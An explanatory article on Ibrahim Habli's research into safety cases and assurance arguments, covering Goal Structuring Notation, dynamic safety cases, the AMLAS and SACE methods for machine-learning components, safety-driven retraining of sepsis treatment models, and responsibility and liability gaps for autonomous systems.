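# Ibrahim Habli on safety cases and assurance arguments for AI

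## Safety cases and Habli's early work on them

Ibrahim Habli is professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York. He works on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft, and Habli has spent much of his career applying them to software, hospitals and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He is research director of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10 million partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation, and also directs SAINTS, a £16 million doctoral programme in AI safety, according to his staff profile, the University of York's *Prof Ibrahim Habli*. In an interview, the University of York's *Professor Ibrahim Habli*, he recalls that he meant to become an economist but applied too late and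 took computer science instead. He worked in industry as a software engineer, then moved to York, drawn by its long record in safety engineering. In 2015, according to the University of York's *Project team* page, he won a Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship and used it to work with the NHS, Britain's public health service, on evidence for the safety of digital systems. Habli calls safety an "open loop" problem. The world keeps changing, so engineers have to keep revising what they believe about a system.

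### What a safety case is

*Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) describes a safety case as an explicit argument supported by a body of evidence. The evidence comes from ordinary engineering: design documents, test results, and analyses of hazards (potential sources of harm) and of risks (how likely a harm is, combined with how severe it would be). Test reports alone do not show that anyone has dealt with every serious risk. The argument explains how the evidence supports that conclusion, so that other people can challenge the reasoning. Sujan and Habli compare the argument to the discussion section of a research paper, and they give medical devices as an example of evidence without a discussion. More than a thousand standards exist for these devices, and regulators use several hundred of them, but regulators do not expect manufacturers to write down why all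 the evidence, taken together, meets the requirements.

British industries adopted safety cases in response to disasters. The nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site. The railways followed after the escalator fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and the derailment at Clapham in 1988, and offshore oil after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, also in 1988. Tim Kelly, a York colleague of Habli's, points out in his lecture slides that these industries already had safety standards, often prescriptive codes (*Introduction to Safety Cases*, 2011).

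A prescriptive code sets out which risks to control and how. Because it is based on past experience, it suits familiar technology but becomes outdated when technology changes quickly. Goal-based regulation sets the safety goal and leaves the developer to show how the system meets it. Developers must still follow the relevant standards or justify not doing so. They must also show that they have reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means considering every reasonable measure, including those that no standard lists. Someone then has to decide to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk. Kelly, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), described the move from prescriptive to goal-based regulation as a shift of responsibility back onto developers and operators. The approach is still in force. Under *RA 1205*, a British military aviation rule,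 every aircraft on the military register needs a safety case, because a simple risk assessment can miss the way risks add up and interact.

Safety cases were in use before the theory behind them was developed. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins recount in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) that in the 1990s Kelly and John McDermid at York, and Bishop and Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard, used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic to make structured argument an explicit part of the safety case. The four also wanted engineers to build the case alongside the system and maintain it for as long as the system runs. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) also dates from those years. It is a diagram language that links claims to the reasoning, context and evidence that support them.

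*Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* (2011), by Denney, Pai and Habli, gives a small example from an experimental unmanned aircraft at NASA's Ames Research Center. One hazard was that the aircraft might drift out of its safe area, and a working autopilot was one defence against this. The claim at the top of the diagram covers part of the autopilot's job, which is to accurately calculate the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boxes at the side give the context, such as which autopilot module and which formula from flight control theory the claim refers to. Below the claim, "strategy" boxes divide the reasoning into two arguments, one that the input is right and one that the computation is right. These lead to three smaller claims, each supported by evidence.

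- The Pitot probe, a tube that senses air pressure, sends correct values to the autopilot. The evidence is a set of datasheets giving a low probability of failure, plus wind-tunnel experiments to calibrate the probe.
- The specification for the calculation is correct. Here the evidence is a review of the formula by the aircraft's design team, with the wind-tunnel data again supporting the calibration constant.
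- The code implements the specification. A proof of correctness, generated with a verification tool, supports this.

The diagram lets a regulator see which parts of the argument to challenge, though it proves nothing by itself. The regulator might ask, for instance, whether the aircraft's own design team should check the formula.

### From product lines to running systems

Habli's early research dealt with product lines, which are families of systems that share parts, such as one engine controller sold in many configurations. A safety argument that holds for one configuration can fail for another because the same part is combined with different ones, and rewriting the case by hand for every variant is slow. Model-based assurance links the argument to the engineers' design models, so that software can trace a claim to the part of the design that supports it and check that the two still agree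 after a change. Habli later had doubts about how much of this work to automate. In 2021, Habli and colleagues suggested that safety cases may work partly because writing one makes engineers understand their system better, in which case automation could remove that benefit. They were also disappointed by argument patterns, the reusable fill-in templates that Kelly had developed in the 1990s, because engineers had reported reusing them very little, particularly between organisations.

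Habli and Kelly's *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases* (2007) distinguishes three things that engineers tend to confuse. The safety case is the engineers' reasoning about why the system is safe enough, the GSN diagram is a depiction that they hope mirrors that reasoning, and the safety case report is a document that elaborates on it. When these differ, a neat diagram can create the illusion of a strong case. Habli makes this point in his slides *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* by captioning a dense GSN diagram "This is not a safety case." He then shows pages from a Boeing 757 reference handbook, followed by the same pages with pilots' annotations. Pilots use the annotated pages, so a safety case based on the printed ones would describe the wrong aircraft operation.

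Software raised a related problem for the choice between prescriptive and goal-based rules. Under a prescriptive software standard, developers gain approval largely by showing that they carried out the required activities. This is evidence about the process, but the regulator wants to know about the product. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) called the distance between the two a "large inductive gap". They proposed to narrow it with an explicit argument about the software itself, showing how each piece of evidence gives assurance that matches the integrity the software needs. Developers can still comply with a prescriptive standard and use the argument to show how much assurance that compliance provides.

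Before Denney, Pai and Habli's work in 2011, a regulator who wanted to know how strong a safety argument was was likely to get a second qualitative argument, about why to have confidence in the first. They tried to quantify that confidence, using the angle-of-attack example. They listed five sources of uncertainty: the sensor may fail; the specification may be wrong; the implementation, or the proof of it, may be wrong; the smaller claims may not be enough to establish the larger one; and the stated context may be inappropriate. They then built a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence comes in. Each node takes one of five values, from "very low" to "very high", which correspond to equal slices of the range from 0 to 1.

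Each node at the edge of the network starts with a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, centred on a prior degree of confidence. The wind-tunnel calibration had a 90% confidence level, so its curve centres on 0.9. So does the curve for the proof of correctness, but that figure expresses a subjective judgement, and the judges were mainly the developers of the theorem prover. Nodes further in take a weighted average of the nodes that feed them. For the claim that the computation is correct, the centre of the curve is

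(100 × *C*ₚ + 100 × *C*ₛ) / 200

where *C*ₚ is confidence in the proof and *C*ₛ confidence in the specification. The variance is one over the sum of the weights, or 0.005. With 0.9 for the proof and 0.7 for the specification, the result centres on 0.8.

Averaging lets a high score offset a low one even when the claim needs both to be high. Suppose the proof scores 0.9 and the specification 0.1. The average is 0.5, yet a nearly certain proof that code matches an almost certainly wrong specification gives no reason to trust the output. Denney, Pai and Habli named the justification of the weights, the conditional probabilities and the shape of the network as open challenges, and meant the numbers to supplement qualitative argument. They also suggest a more modest benefit that is easier to accept, which is that an assessor can ask where a score came from once someone has written it next to a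 piece of evidence.

The same three researchers then addressed the problem that safety cases become outdated. A safety case relies on a particular design, configuration and environment, a list of hazards, and estimates of risk, all of which can change once the system is in use. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed keeping the argument connected to the running system, using aviation as their example. Habli sets out the lifecycle in four steps.

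1. **Identify.** Engineers look for "assurance deficits", the sources of uncertainty in the case, and tie each to a variable they can measure or assess in the system or its environment.
2. **Monitor.** They collect data on those variables from operations, maintenance and incident reports. The aim is to catch precursors of hazardous behaviour as well as outright failures.
3. **Analyse.** They check the data against thresholds and update their confidence in the claims affected. Claims depend on one another, so a change in one has to carry through to the rest.
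4. **Respond.** They change the system, the argument or both, as far as possible by rules agreed in advance.

Under one of these rules, if air traffic grows denser than the argument assumed, software removes the branch that depended on that assumption. Under another, if confidence in a claim falls below a set level, software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence behind it.

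Habli responds to the objection that nobody can monitor for a surprise by arguing that accidents are rarely total surprises. He says the information usually existed, but it was hard to find or complicated to analyse, or people gave it low priority. That is plausible, but someone must still choose what to monitor, and his slides leave open how to identify the most important deficits. Uptake has been slow. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2023), NASA researchers including Denney and Pai still presented extending safety cases into operation as ongoing work. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues found in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025) that practical applications were still scarce ten years after the original paper.

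### Do safety cases work?

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, found serious weaknesses in it and in risk management across the organisations that designed, operated and assessed the aircraft. He warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety", which Habli quotes beside his captioned diagram. Critics of safety cases have since used the Nimrod as their main example of a paper exercise.

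Defenders of safety cases have drawn the opposite lesson from the same review, because Haddon-Cave also concluded that the RAF would not have lost the aircraft if the safety case had been "prepared with proper skill, care and attention". In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Hawkins takes this as support for the view that safety cases are crucial, while granting that engineers often fail to use them effectively. The defence is fair up to a point, but if every safety case that precedes an accident counts as badly made, no accident could ever be evidence against the method.

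Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, went further in 2011 and suggested that safety cases may do harm, quite apart from their cost. Her most serious charge is confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. Habli and colleagues accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism. They reject another common complaint, that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, as a false premise.

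Neither side has much data. Sujan and Habli, drawing on a 2020 paper by the researcher Graydon, concede that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases improve outcomes, and give two reasons. Safety cases are used in industries where catastrophes are rare, so it is hard to judge any one regulatory tool by accident counts. Practice also varies widely, and people seldom specify which benefit they expect or how safety cases should produce it. Regulators and companies therefore adopt safety cases because they seem like a good idea. An effect might have been measured for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. Prompted by many incident reports, the US Food and Drug Administration drafted guidance in 2010 recommending safety cases for these pumps, but more than a decade later nobody had evaluated how this had affected the rate of adverse events.

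Habli and his colleagues have looked most closely at whether safety cases can be adopted in new fields in their work on healthcare. Sujan, Habli, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed how Britain's safety-critical industries use safety cases and what hospitals might learn from them. They concluded that safety cases could work in healthcare if tailored to its regulators and to the way it frames and evidences patient safety. They also noted a lack of empirical evaluation in the industries they reviewed. In 2017 Sujan, Habli, Pozzi and colleagues, in *How can health care organisations make and justify decisions about risk reduction?*, followed the review with a consensus exercise among healthcare stakeholders. One difficulty is that ALARP does not fit healthcare neatly, because a hospital cannot decline to treat an ageing population and its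 budget comes from the government. It therefore needs its own way of trading risk against cost.

In *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?*, Habli, White, Sujan and colleagues (2018) examined practice through three workshops with 34 clinicians and engineers in England. They found a systematic approach to risk management and real involvement of clinicians, but also hazard analysis that lacked depth and clarity, and too little support from organisations. The lack of credible public examples, which they considered a major deficit, left anyone writing a first clinical safety case with almost nothing to copy or challenge.

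Smart infusion pumps show what a hospital might gain from a safety case. A national investigation in 2020 found that the organisations it examined did not understand well enough who would use the pumps, how the pumps would connect to other systems or what new risks they brought. Sujan and Habli describe how a safety case would have made these matters explicit. It would have to cover the drug library that hospital staff write for the pump, and its hazards would include a doctor confused by a non-standard concentration as well as a broken pump. After deployment, staff could audit the pump's logs to see whether nurses and doctors overrode it more often than the argument assumed. However, Sujan and Habli advised against relying on safety cases as a mandatory regulatory instrument, at least in the short term. A successful regime needs, among other things, a competent independent regulator and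 an established framework for managing hazards, and most health systems lacked these. They preferred to start by using safety cases as a tool for improvement.

Later figures support their caution about mandates. Manufacturers of health IT for the NHS in England have had to submit clinical safety cases since 2013, as Sujan and Habli note in a later article, but authorities enforced the standards only for systems that connect directly to national infrastructure. In 2025 researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. About 70% of the digital technologies that the 204 respondents reported, or more than 10,000, had no documented clinical safety assurance, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. This suggests that a partly enforced requirement produced rather few safety cases, though the figures don't measure whether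 a good safety case prevents harm.

Healthcare could provide better evidence than aviation on whether documented assurance improves safety, because adverse events in hospitals are common enough for statistical analysis and medicine has a tradition of evaluating complicated interventions. Many health technologies lack documented assurance, so researchers could in principle compare them with those that have it, though hospitals that document assurance probably differ in other ways too.

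In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins set out how safety cases should be studied and warned that without such research their field risked a crisis of legitimacy. The best existing review, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill in 2017, had extracted seven claims about the value of safety cases, such as that they organise information better than conventional methods. It relied entirely on published literature and interviews. Habli and his colleagues asked for "process theories", which describe step by step how writing a safety case changes what engineers do and how that changes safety. They argued that testing one such theory against the assumption of no effect would be pointless because a safety case always has some effect, if only by taking money from other safety work. They wanted researchers to compare rival theories instead, including ones unflattering to safety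 cases.

Their worked example compares three ways to justify airborne software: a GSN safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the records that developers produce under DO-178C, a software standard for aircraft. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers better understood how the software contributed to hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. Habli and his co-authors expected the results to depend on how novel the system was. They hypothesised that a more rigorous and explicit argument would make very little difference for conventional rule-based software controlling the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner. They thought it would reduce safety events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself, at least until mathematical formality starts to hide the uncertainties that are hard to formalise.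 They admitted that the full study would be expensive, doubted whether industry would pay for it, and recommended starting with case studies inside real engineering projects because these were more practicable.

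## Assuring machine learning in vehicles and hospitals

The autopilot in the NASA example used a formula that engineers could review and check the code against. Nobody can write such a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, so developers use machine learning. They collect labelled images and let an algorithm adjust a model until its outputs match the labels well enough. This leaves them without the full specification that the older arguments relied on.

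Autonomous systems are also moving into less controlled settings. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), which Habli co-wrote, points out that autonomous trains have run on London's Docklands Light Railway for some time with a good safety record. Physical barriers keep people off the tracks, and signals control the traffic. A self-driving car has to cope with whatever happens on the road, and its goal is only partly defined. A person driving from York to London fills in the details on the way, but when a machine drives, its developers have to settle those details.

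Models are also opaque. When ordinary software fails a test, an engineer can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that it is much harder to see how to change a trained model to fix a problem, and that machine-learning developers often treat the requirements as implicit in the data. This is convenient for common situations, but accidents are rare, so the data may contain few examples of the events that matter most for safety.

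McDermid and colleagues think safety engineering can build on its existing methods. Engineers still need to analyse hazards and look for single points of failure. The York group, including Habli, wrote two methods to supplement that work: AMLAS for the machine-learning component and SACE for the whole autonomous system.

### AMLAS

AMLAS has six stages. Developers work through them while they build the model, and go back whenever they find a problem in a later stage. At the end of each stage, they fill in an argument pattern in GSN. One of the guidance's running examples is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

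In the first stage, developers define what the component is responsible for. The car's engineers have already analysed its hazards, and one resulting requirement is that the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. Developers claim that the component meets such requirements in a defined environment. To support this claim, they describe the environment, the car's architecture and the component's role, including any backup sensor or human supervisor that reduces the demands on the component. They also state the assumption that the requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole car must justify.

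A neural network cannot use a phrase like "correct position", so in the second stage developers translate it into specific requirements. The box the model draws around a pedestrian might have to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. The model might also have to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in any pose and across a range of lighting. Developers claim that a model meeting these requirements would also meet the original one, and they support the claim with expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. The translation can go wrong in many ways. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30, but a plain accuracy score counts each as one error.

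The third stage concerns the data. Developers claim that their data are good enough to make a safe model possible. To support this, they write requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and check the data against them. They need separate datasets for building the model, for their own tests and for independent verification. Completeness is hard to achieve because the conditions multiply. For a system that reads 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. Developers have to find any that are missing, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have such gaps, and want developers to record them and explain why they are tolerable. Their example of poor balance is a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney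 failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

In the fourth stage, developers claim that they built the model appropriately. They support this with their test results and a log of why they chose this type of model, how they tuned it and what trade-offs they made. If the detector does badly in bright sunlight, they may have to return to the third stage and collect more images taken in those conditions.

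In verification, the fifth stage, the verifiers must be independent of the developers. They look for realistic cases that might break the model and hide them from the developers, who could otherwise produce a model that passes those cases but fails on similar ones. The claim is that the model meets every safety requirement on inputs it did not encounter during development. Each requirement needs at least one test or mathematical proof to support it, though a proof can be less useful than it sounds. For example, a proof that a network gives the same answer for one image as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.06 gives a user little idea of how the network will behave in rain.

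In the last stage, developers put the model into the car and argue that it still meets its requirements there and will keep meeting them in use. They test the car in scenarios such as changing lanes or stopping at a red light. They also predict the model's likely errors so they can design the rest of the car to tolerate them. For example, pedestrians do not vanish, so the car can ignore the gap when the detector misses one for a few frames. The car must also monitor whether the assumptions behind the argument still hold. If developers built the detector for daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

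A critic can trace the resulting argument from a hazard on the road to a particular dataset, which is an improvement over a single accuracy figure. The argument is weakest where it relies on tests and proofs to represent the real system. Hawkins and colleagues do not develop the claims that the test platform resembles the real one and that the mathematical model in a proof behaves like the trained network. McDermid and colleagues also concede that the York methods do not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. A developer could therefore complete all six stages with weak evidence, and a regulator would have to identify the weakness.

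### SACE

AMLAS takes the car's safety requirements as given, so a detector that passes every stage can still end up in a dangerous car. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) covers the whole system in eight phases, which McDermid and colleagues summarise.

Engineers begin with the operating context, because the same humanoid robot presents different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home. They then identify hazardous scenarios. In a complicated setting they can realistically do this only one scenario at a time, so the safety case also has to include an argument that they have considered enough of them. Next, they define the safe operating concept, an abstract account of how the system will stay safe in normal conditions, in difficult ones such as a sudden rainstorm, and after failures such as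 a lost communications link. For a self-driving car, it would include giving way to emergency vehicles. McDermid and colleagues remark that driverless cars do not always do this, and cite a 2023 news report of one crashing in San Francisco.

Engineers derive safety requirements from the safe operating concept and divide them among the system's parts. The requirements for a machine-learning component are the input to the first stage of AMLAS, and the finished argument about the component becomes part of the argument about the system. Two other York methods help engineers divide the requirements. They use one to look for errors in the system's picture of its surroundings, and the other to look for decisions that would be dangerous even if that picture were perfect. Engineers also work upwards from individual failures, such as a missed object, to check that the safe operating concept covers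 them. They verify the whole system with tests and simulation.

One phase covers what happens when the system leaves its intended context, since it is unrealistic to assume it never will. The system must then stay safe even where handing control to a person would be infeasible or unethical. In the AMLAS example, a car returns control to its driver at dusk, and that handover needs its own argument. McDermid and colleagues warn that cars that share control with a driver may be riskier than more fully automated ones, because people find it hard to supervise automation and take over from it.

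### A model for treating sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) puts hospital mortality among patients with septic shock, who need these drugs, at over 40%. Doctors still debate the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

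*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton, Habli and colleagues, 2021) starts with a published model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns which choices tend to lead to a reward, here mainly the patient's survival for 90 days. It learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of American intensive-care records.

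The team first worked out how doctors would use the model. A doctor chooses a dose, then sees the model's recommendation, then makes the final decision. Recording the doctor's initial choice allows researchers to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then searched for hazards, using prompts such as "omission" and "late". They found six in the delivery of vasopressors. They listed 19 possible causes for one of these hazards, a sudden change of dose, and only five lay in the model's design or training. Others included a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error, and a doctor who accepts a sharp change because the model recommended it.

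Sudden changes in dose are dangerous because norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes. A sharp drop can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Jia and colleagues treated a change between consecutive doses as hazardous if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. They found the largest change between consecutive doses for each of 2,160 test patients.

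| Source of the doses | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Retrained model | 170 | 8% |

Nothing in the original model's training had discouraged jumps. The team added an input, the change in dose relative to the previous one, and dropped another, the number of time steps in the patient's treatment so far. They also added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

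loss = prediction error + λ₁ × max(|*Q*| − 20, 0) + λ₂ × max(|*V*| − 0.75, 0)

*Q* is the model's estimate of the future reward from a given dose. The middle term, which the original model had, discourages extreme estimates. *V* is the recommended dose of vasopressor minus the previous dose. The new last term is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows beyond that, and the constant λ₂ sets the weight of that penalty.

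Retraining cut the number of affected patients by 77.5%, and Jia and colleagues concluded that the model now met their requirement that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". This seems generous, as 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate and the requirement gives no figure for "close". The 0.75 threshold is also awkwardly placed, because the model chooses among five vasopressor levels with median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. By these medians, a jump from zero to the top level exceeds the threshold, but a jump from 0.04 to the top is 0.746, so it is neither penalised nor counted. The problem may be small in practice. In an earlier account of the experiment, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) described the new recommendations as much smoother overall.

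None of this shows that patients would do better, because nobody received the model's doses. The 2020 paper ruled out testing on real patients for ethical, legal and safety reasons and used the records to estimate how much reward each policy would earn. The estimates were 7.16 for the clinicians, 10.9 for the original model and 8.07 for the retrained model. On these figures, the safety changes removed about three-quarters of the model's advantage over clinicians, though the estimates depend on a simulation that the team built from past data.

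The same paper reports that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the model's recommendations, and treats this as evidence that the model works. This evidence is weak, because the original model showed the same pattern despite recommending large jumps in dose for more than four times as many patients as the retrained one. Very sick patients may also get unusual doses, so a mismatch with the model could simply identify people who were already likely to die. The researchers had turned to machine learning because evidence suggested that current sepsis treatment was suboptimal, and a model that copied clinicians perfectly would not improve it.

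Jia and her co-authors doubted that any strategy learned from old records would stay correct for long, and pointed to a 2019 framework by McDermid, Jia and Habli as a basis for monitoring such systems in use. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a paper presenting a reinforcement learning benchmark, cites their finding about sudden doses in a warning against drawing conclusions about treatment from the benchmark.

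### Explanations as evidence

The sepsis safety case develops the argument for one hazard, a sudden change in vasopressor dose, and leaves the other vasopressor hazards and the fluids for later. Its argument is that several barriers control the risk. One is interpretability, on the reasoning that a doctor who understands a recommendation is better able to reject a bad one.

As evidence, Jia and colleagues trained simpler models to imitate the retrained model and the clinicians, and ranked the inputs by importance. A standard score of organ failure came first for both, while gender mattered little. These results are reassuring about the model in general but give the barrier rather little support, because the simpler models predicted whether a patient would receive a vasopressor at all, whereas the hazard concerns how much the patient receives. A ranking over the whole dataset also does not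 show a doctor why the model recommends raising a particular patient's dose. Jia and colleagues caution that the database records what clinicians did, not necessarily what they had in mind.

The AMLAS guidance would set a higher standard for such evidence. Under it, developers count interpretability as a safety requirement only if they can link it to a safety outcome, and they may have to test it on people. For a system that diagnoses eye disease, they could show clinicians the system's intermediate image maps without the diagnosis and check whether the clinicians can interpret them.

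### The AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues, again including Habli, applied AMLAS to a different sepsis model, the AI Clinician from Imperial College London, in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). Critics had objected that the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure. In a reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), its developers conceded that it might have learned some wrong decisions and was not ready for clinical use.

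Festor and colleagues defined four kinds of unsafe decision, covering too little or too much of each treatment. One is giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. They then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Across 984,269 data points, the clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

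Jia and colleagues had used clinicians as the standard of safe dosing, but in the study by Festor and colleagues the clinicians did worst. When patients had very low blood pressure, doctors gave no vasopressors and little or no fluid 53.7% of the time, which counted as unsafe. A definition that makes more than half of expert decisions unsafe deserves some suspicion, and an explanation technique gave further reason to doubt it. Festor and colleagues used the technique to analyse which features of patients went with these decisions, and found that the patients tended to be less sick. They suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. The data probably also included some dying patients for whom doctors had stopped active treatment.

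The study shows that developers can train a model to make fewer of the decisions that experts list as dangerous. Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions, and they left out AMLAS's data management stage and its deployment testing. They note that whether doctors follow the advice may depend on the tool's design and the quality of its explanations. Bedside clinicians would have to try the tool to find out, because old records don't show how they would respond to it.

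### Use outside York

AMLAS has the longer record of use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, built with the AMLAS process and its 34 pieces of documented evidence. None of AMLAS's developers took part, so it is better evidence than York's own studies that outsiders can follow the method. McDermid and colleagues also describe work with Craft Prospect, a British satellite company, on a system that detects wildfires from orbit, where an error in a fire's location or size could endanger firefighters. In April 2026 Murali, a safety engineer at Thales, gave a talk titled *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, which described aligning the assurance of naval sensing systems with AMLAS and making it stricter as human control decreases. Engineers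 found the method usable in these examples, but in none of them does a regulator approve a product on the basis of an AMLAS safety case.

For hospitals, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds considerations to review alongside each part of AMLAS. McDermid and colleagues say that the York work is shaping healthcare regulation and that they are working with the British Standards Institution on standards for aerospace, cars and healthcare. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) draws on SACE in its method for trains still at the concept stage, so that developers can judge whether a design is feasible before they invest heavily in it.

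Researchers at York have continued to work on both methods. Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2025) presented AMLAS in an engineering journal article, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), including Habli, issued version 1.1 of the SACE guidance in July 2026.

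## Responsibility, ethics and the BIG argument

Engineers can follow AMLAS and SACE closely without settling who should answer for an accident, or whether the people who bear the residual risk benefit. Choices that look purely technical can raise both questions. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the Safety of Autonomous Systems*, discuss a self-driving car that positions itself in its lane closer to a small car than to a truck. This lowers the risk to its passengers but puts their safety ahead of the safety of the people in the small car, so the self-driving car's designers would have to justify the choice ethically as well as in the safety case. Between 2018 and 2025, Habli worked with philosophers, lawyers and doctors to bring such questions into the safety case.

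### Three gaps

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) described three gaps that arise when people hand decisions to a machine. One of their examples is a car that drives itself through a city with no driver ready to take over.

The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. When an obstacle blocks the lane, a human driver may cross a solid white line to get round it. A car that never crosses the line could surprise other drivers and get hit from behind, but nobody can list every situation in which breaking the rule is right. With machine learning, designers don't have to write that list, but they have to show that what the car has learned matches what they meant. An image classifier might give an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one frame, then a 26% chance in an almost identical frame, with a 67% chance of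 being a road sign.

The responsibility gap concerns moral blame. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people deserve blame only for what they controlled and could have understood, though ignorance due to negligence does not excuse them. Designers who could neither fully specify the car's behaviour nor foresee it meet these conditions only weakly.

The liability gap concerns compensation. Under English law, someone injured by an employee's bad driving at work can claim from the employer without proving that the employer did anything wrong. This vicarious liability requires the employee to have committed a civil wrong. A car cannot commit one because it is not a legal person, so a company that replaces its drivers with software escapes this kind of claim. The victim could pursue the manufacturer instead, but would find it very hard to prove that a learning system was defective when it left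 the factory. In 2018 Parliament made the insurers of self-driving cars liable, but that law does not cover other autonomous systems. Burton and colleagues propose a general rule that would make the user of a machine liable as if the machine were an employee. Otherwise, they argue, the law gives companies a reason to replace people with machines even when the machines are more dangerous.

To narrow the responsibility gap, Burton and colleagues propose reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls in which people compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revise either until the two fit. For the car, a panel with technical knowledge and nothing to gain would judge borderline scenarios from simulations, such as breaking the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. Designers would then have firmer control over what they specify. The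 method can only help so far, because the problem began with the fact that no specification can be complete. Burton and colleagues call it a partial solution that does not cover events after the design stage. They also want the safety case to show how responsibility is divided between manufacturer, operator and user.

### Who answers for harm

A tool such as the AI Clinician only advises, and the doctor makes the final decision. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter object to holding the doctor accountable for the result on that basis, because the doctor has no control over how the software arrives at its advice and often cannot find out. The software works only from recorded data, so it might recommend more fluids when any doctor at the bedside could see that the patient is already waterlogged.

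They argue that the tool adds little if doctors form their own opinion every time, but that doctors who accept its advice blindly lose the control and understanding that would make it fair to blame them. The first claim seems too strong. In the sepsis workflow that Jia and colleagues studied, the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the recommendation. A second opinion can still be useful when it differs from the first. Its value depends on whether doctors change their minds for the better, which researchers could measure.

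Habli, Lawton and Porter want to include developers and safety engineers when assessing who is accountable for harm to a patient, but they concede that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions for blame. They therefore call for some consensus, before a hospital starts using an AI system, on how much loss of control and understanding is acceptable.

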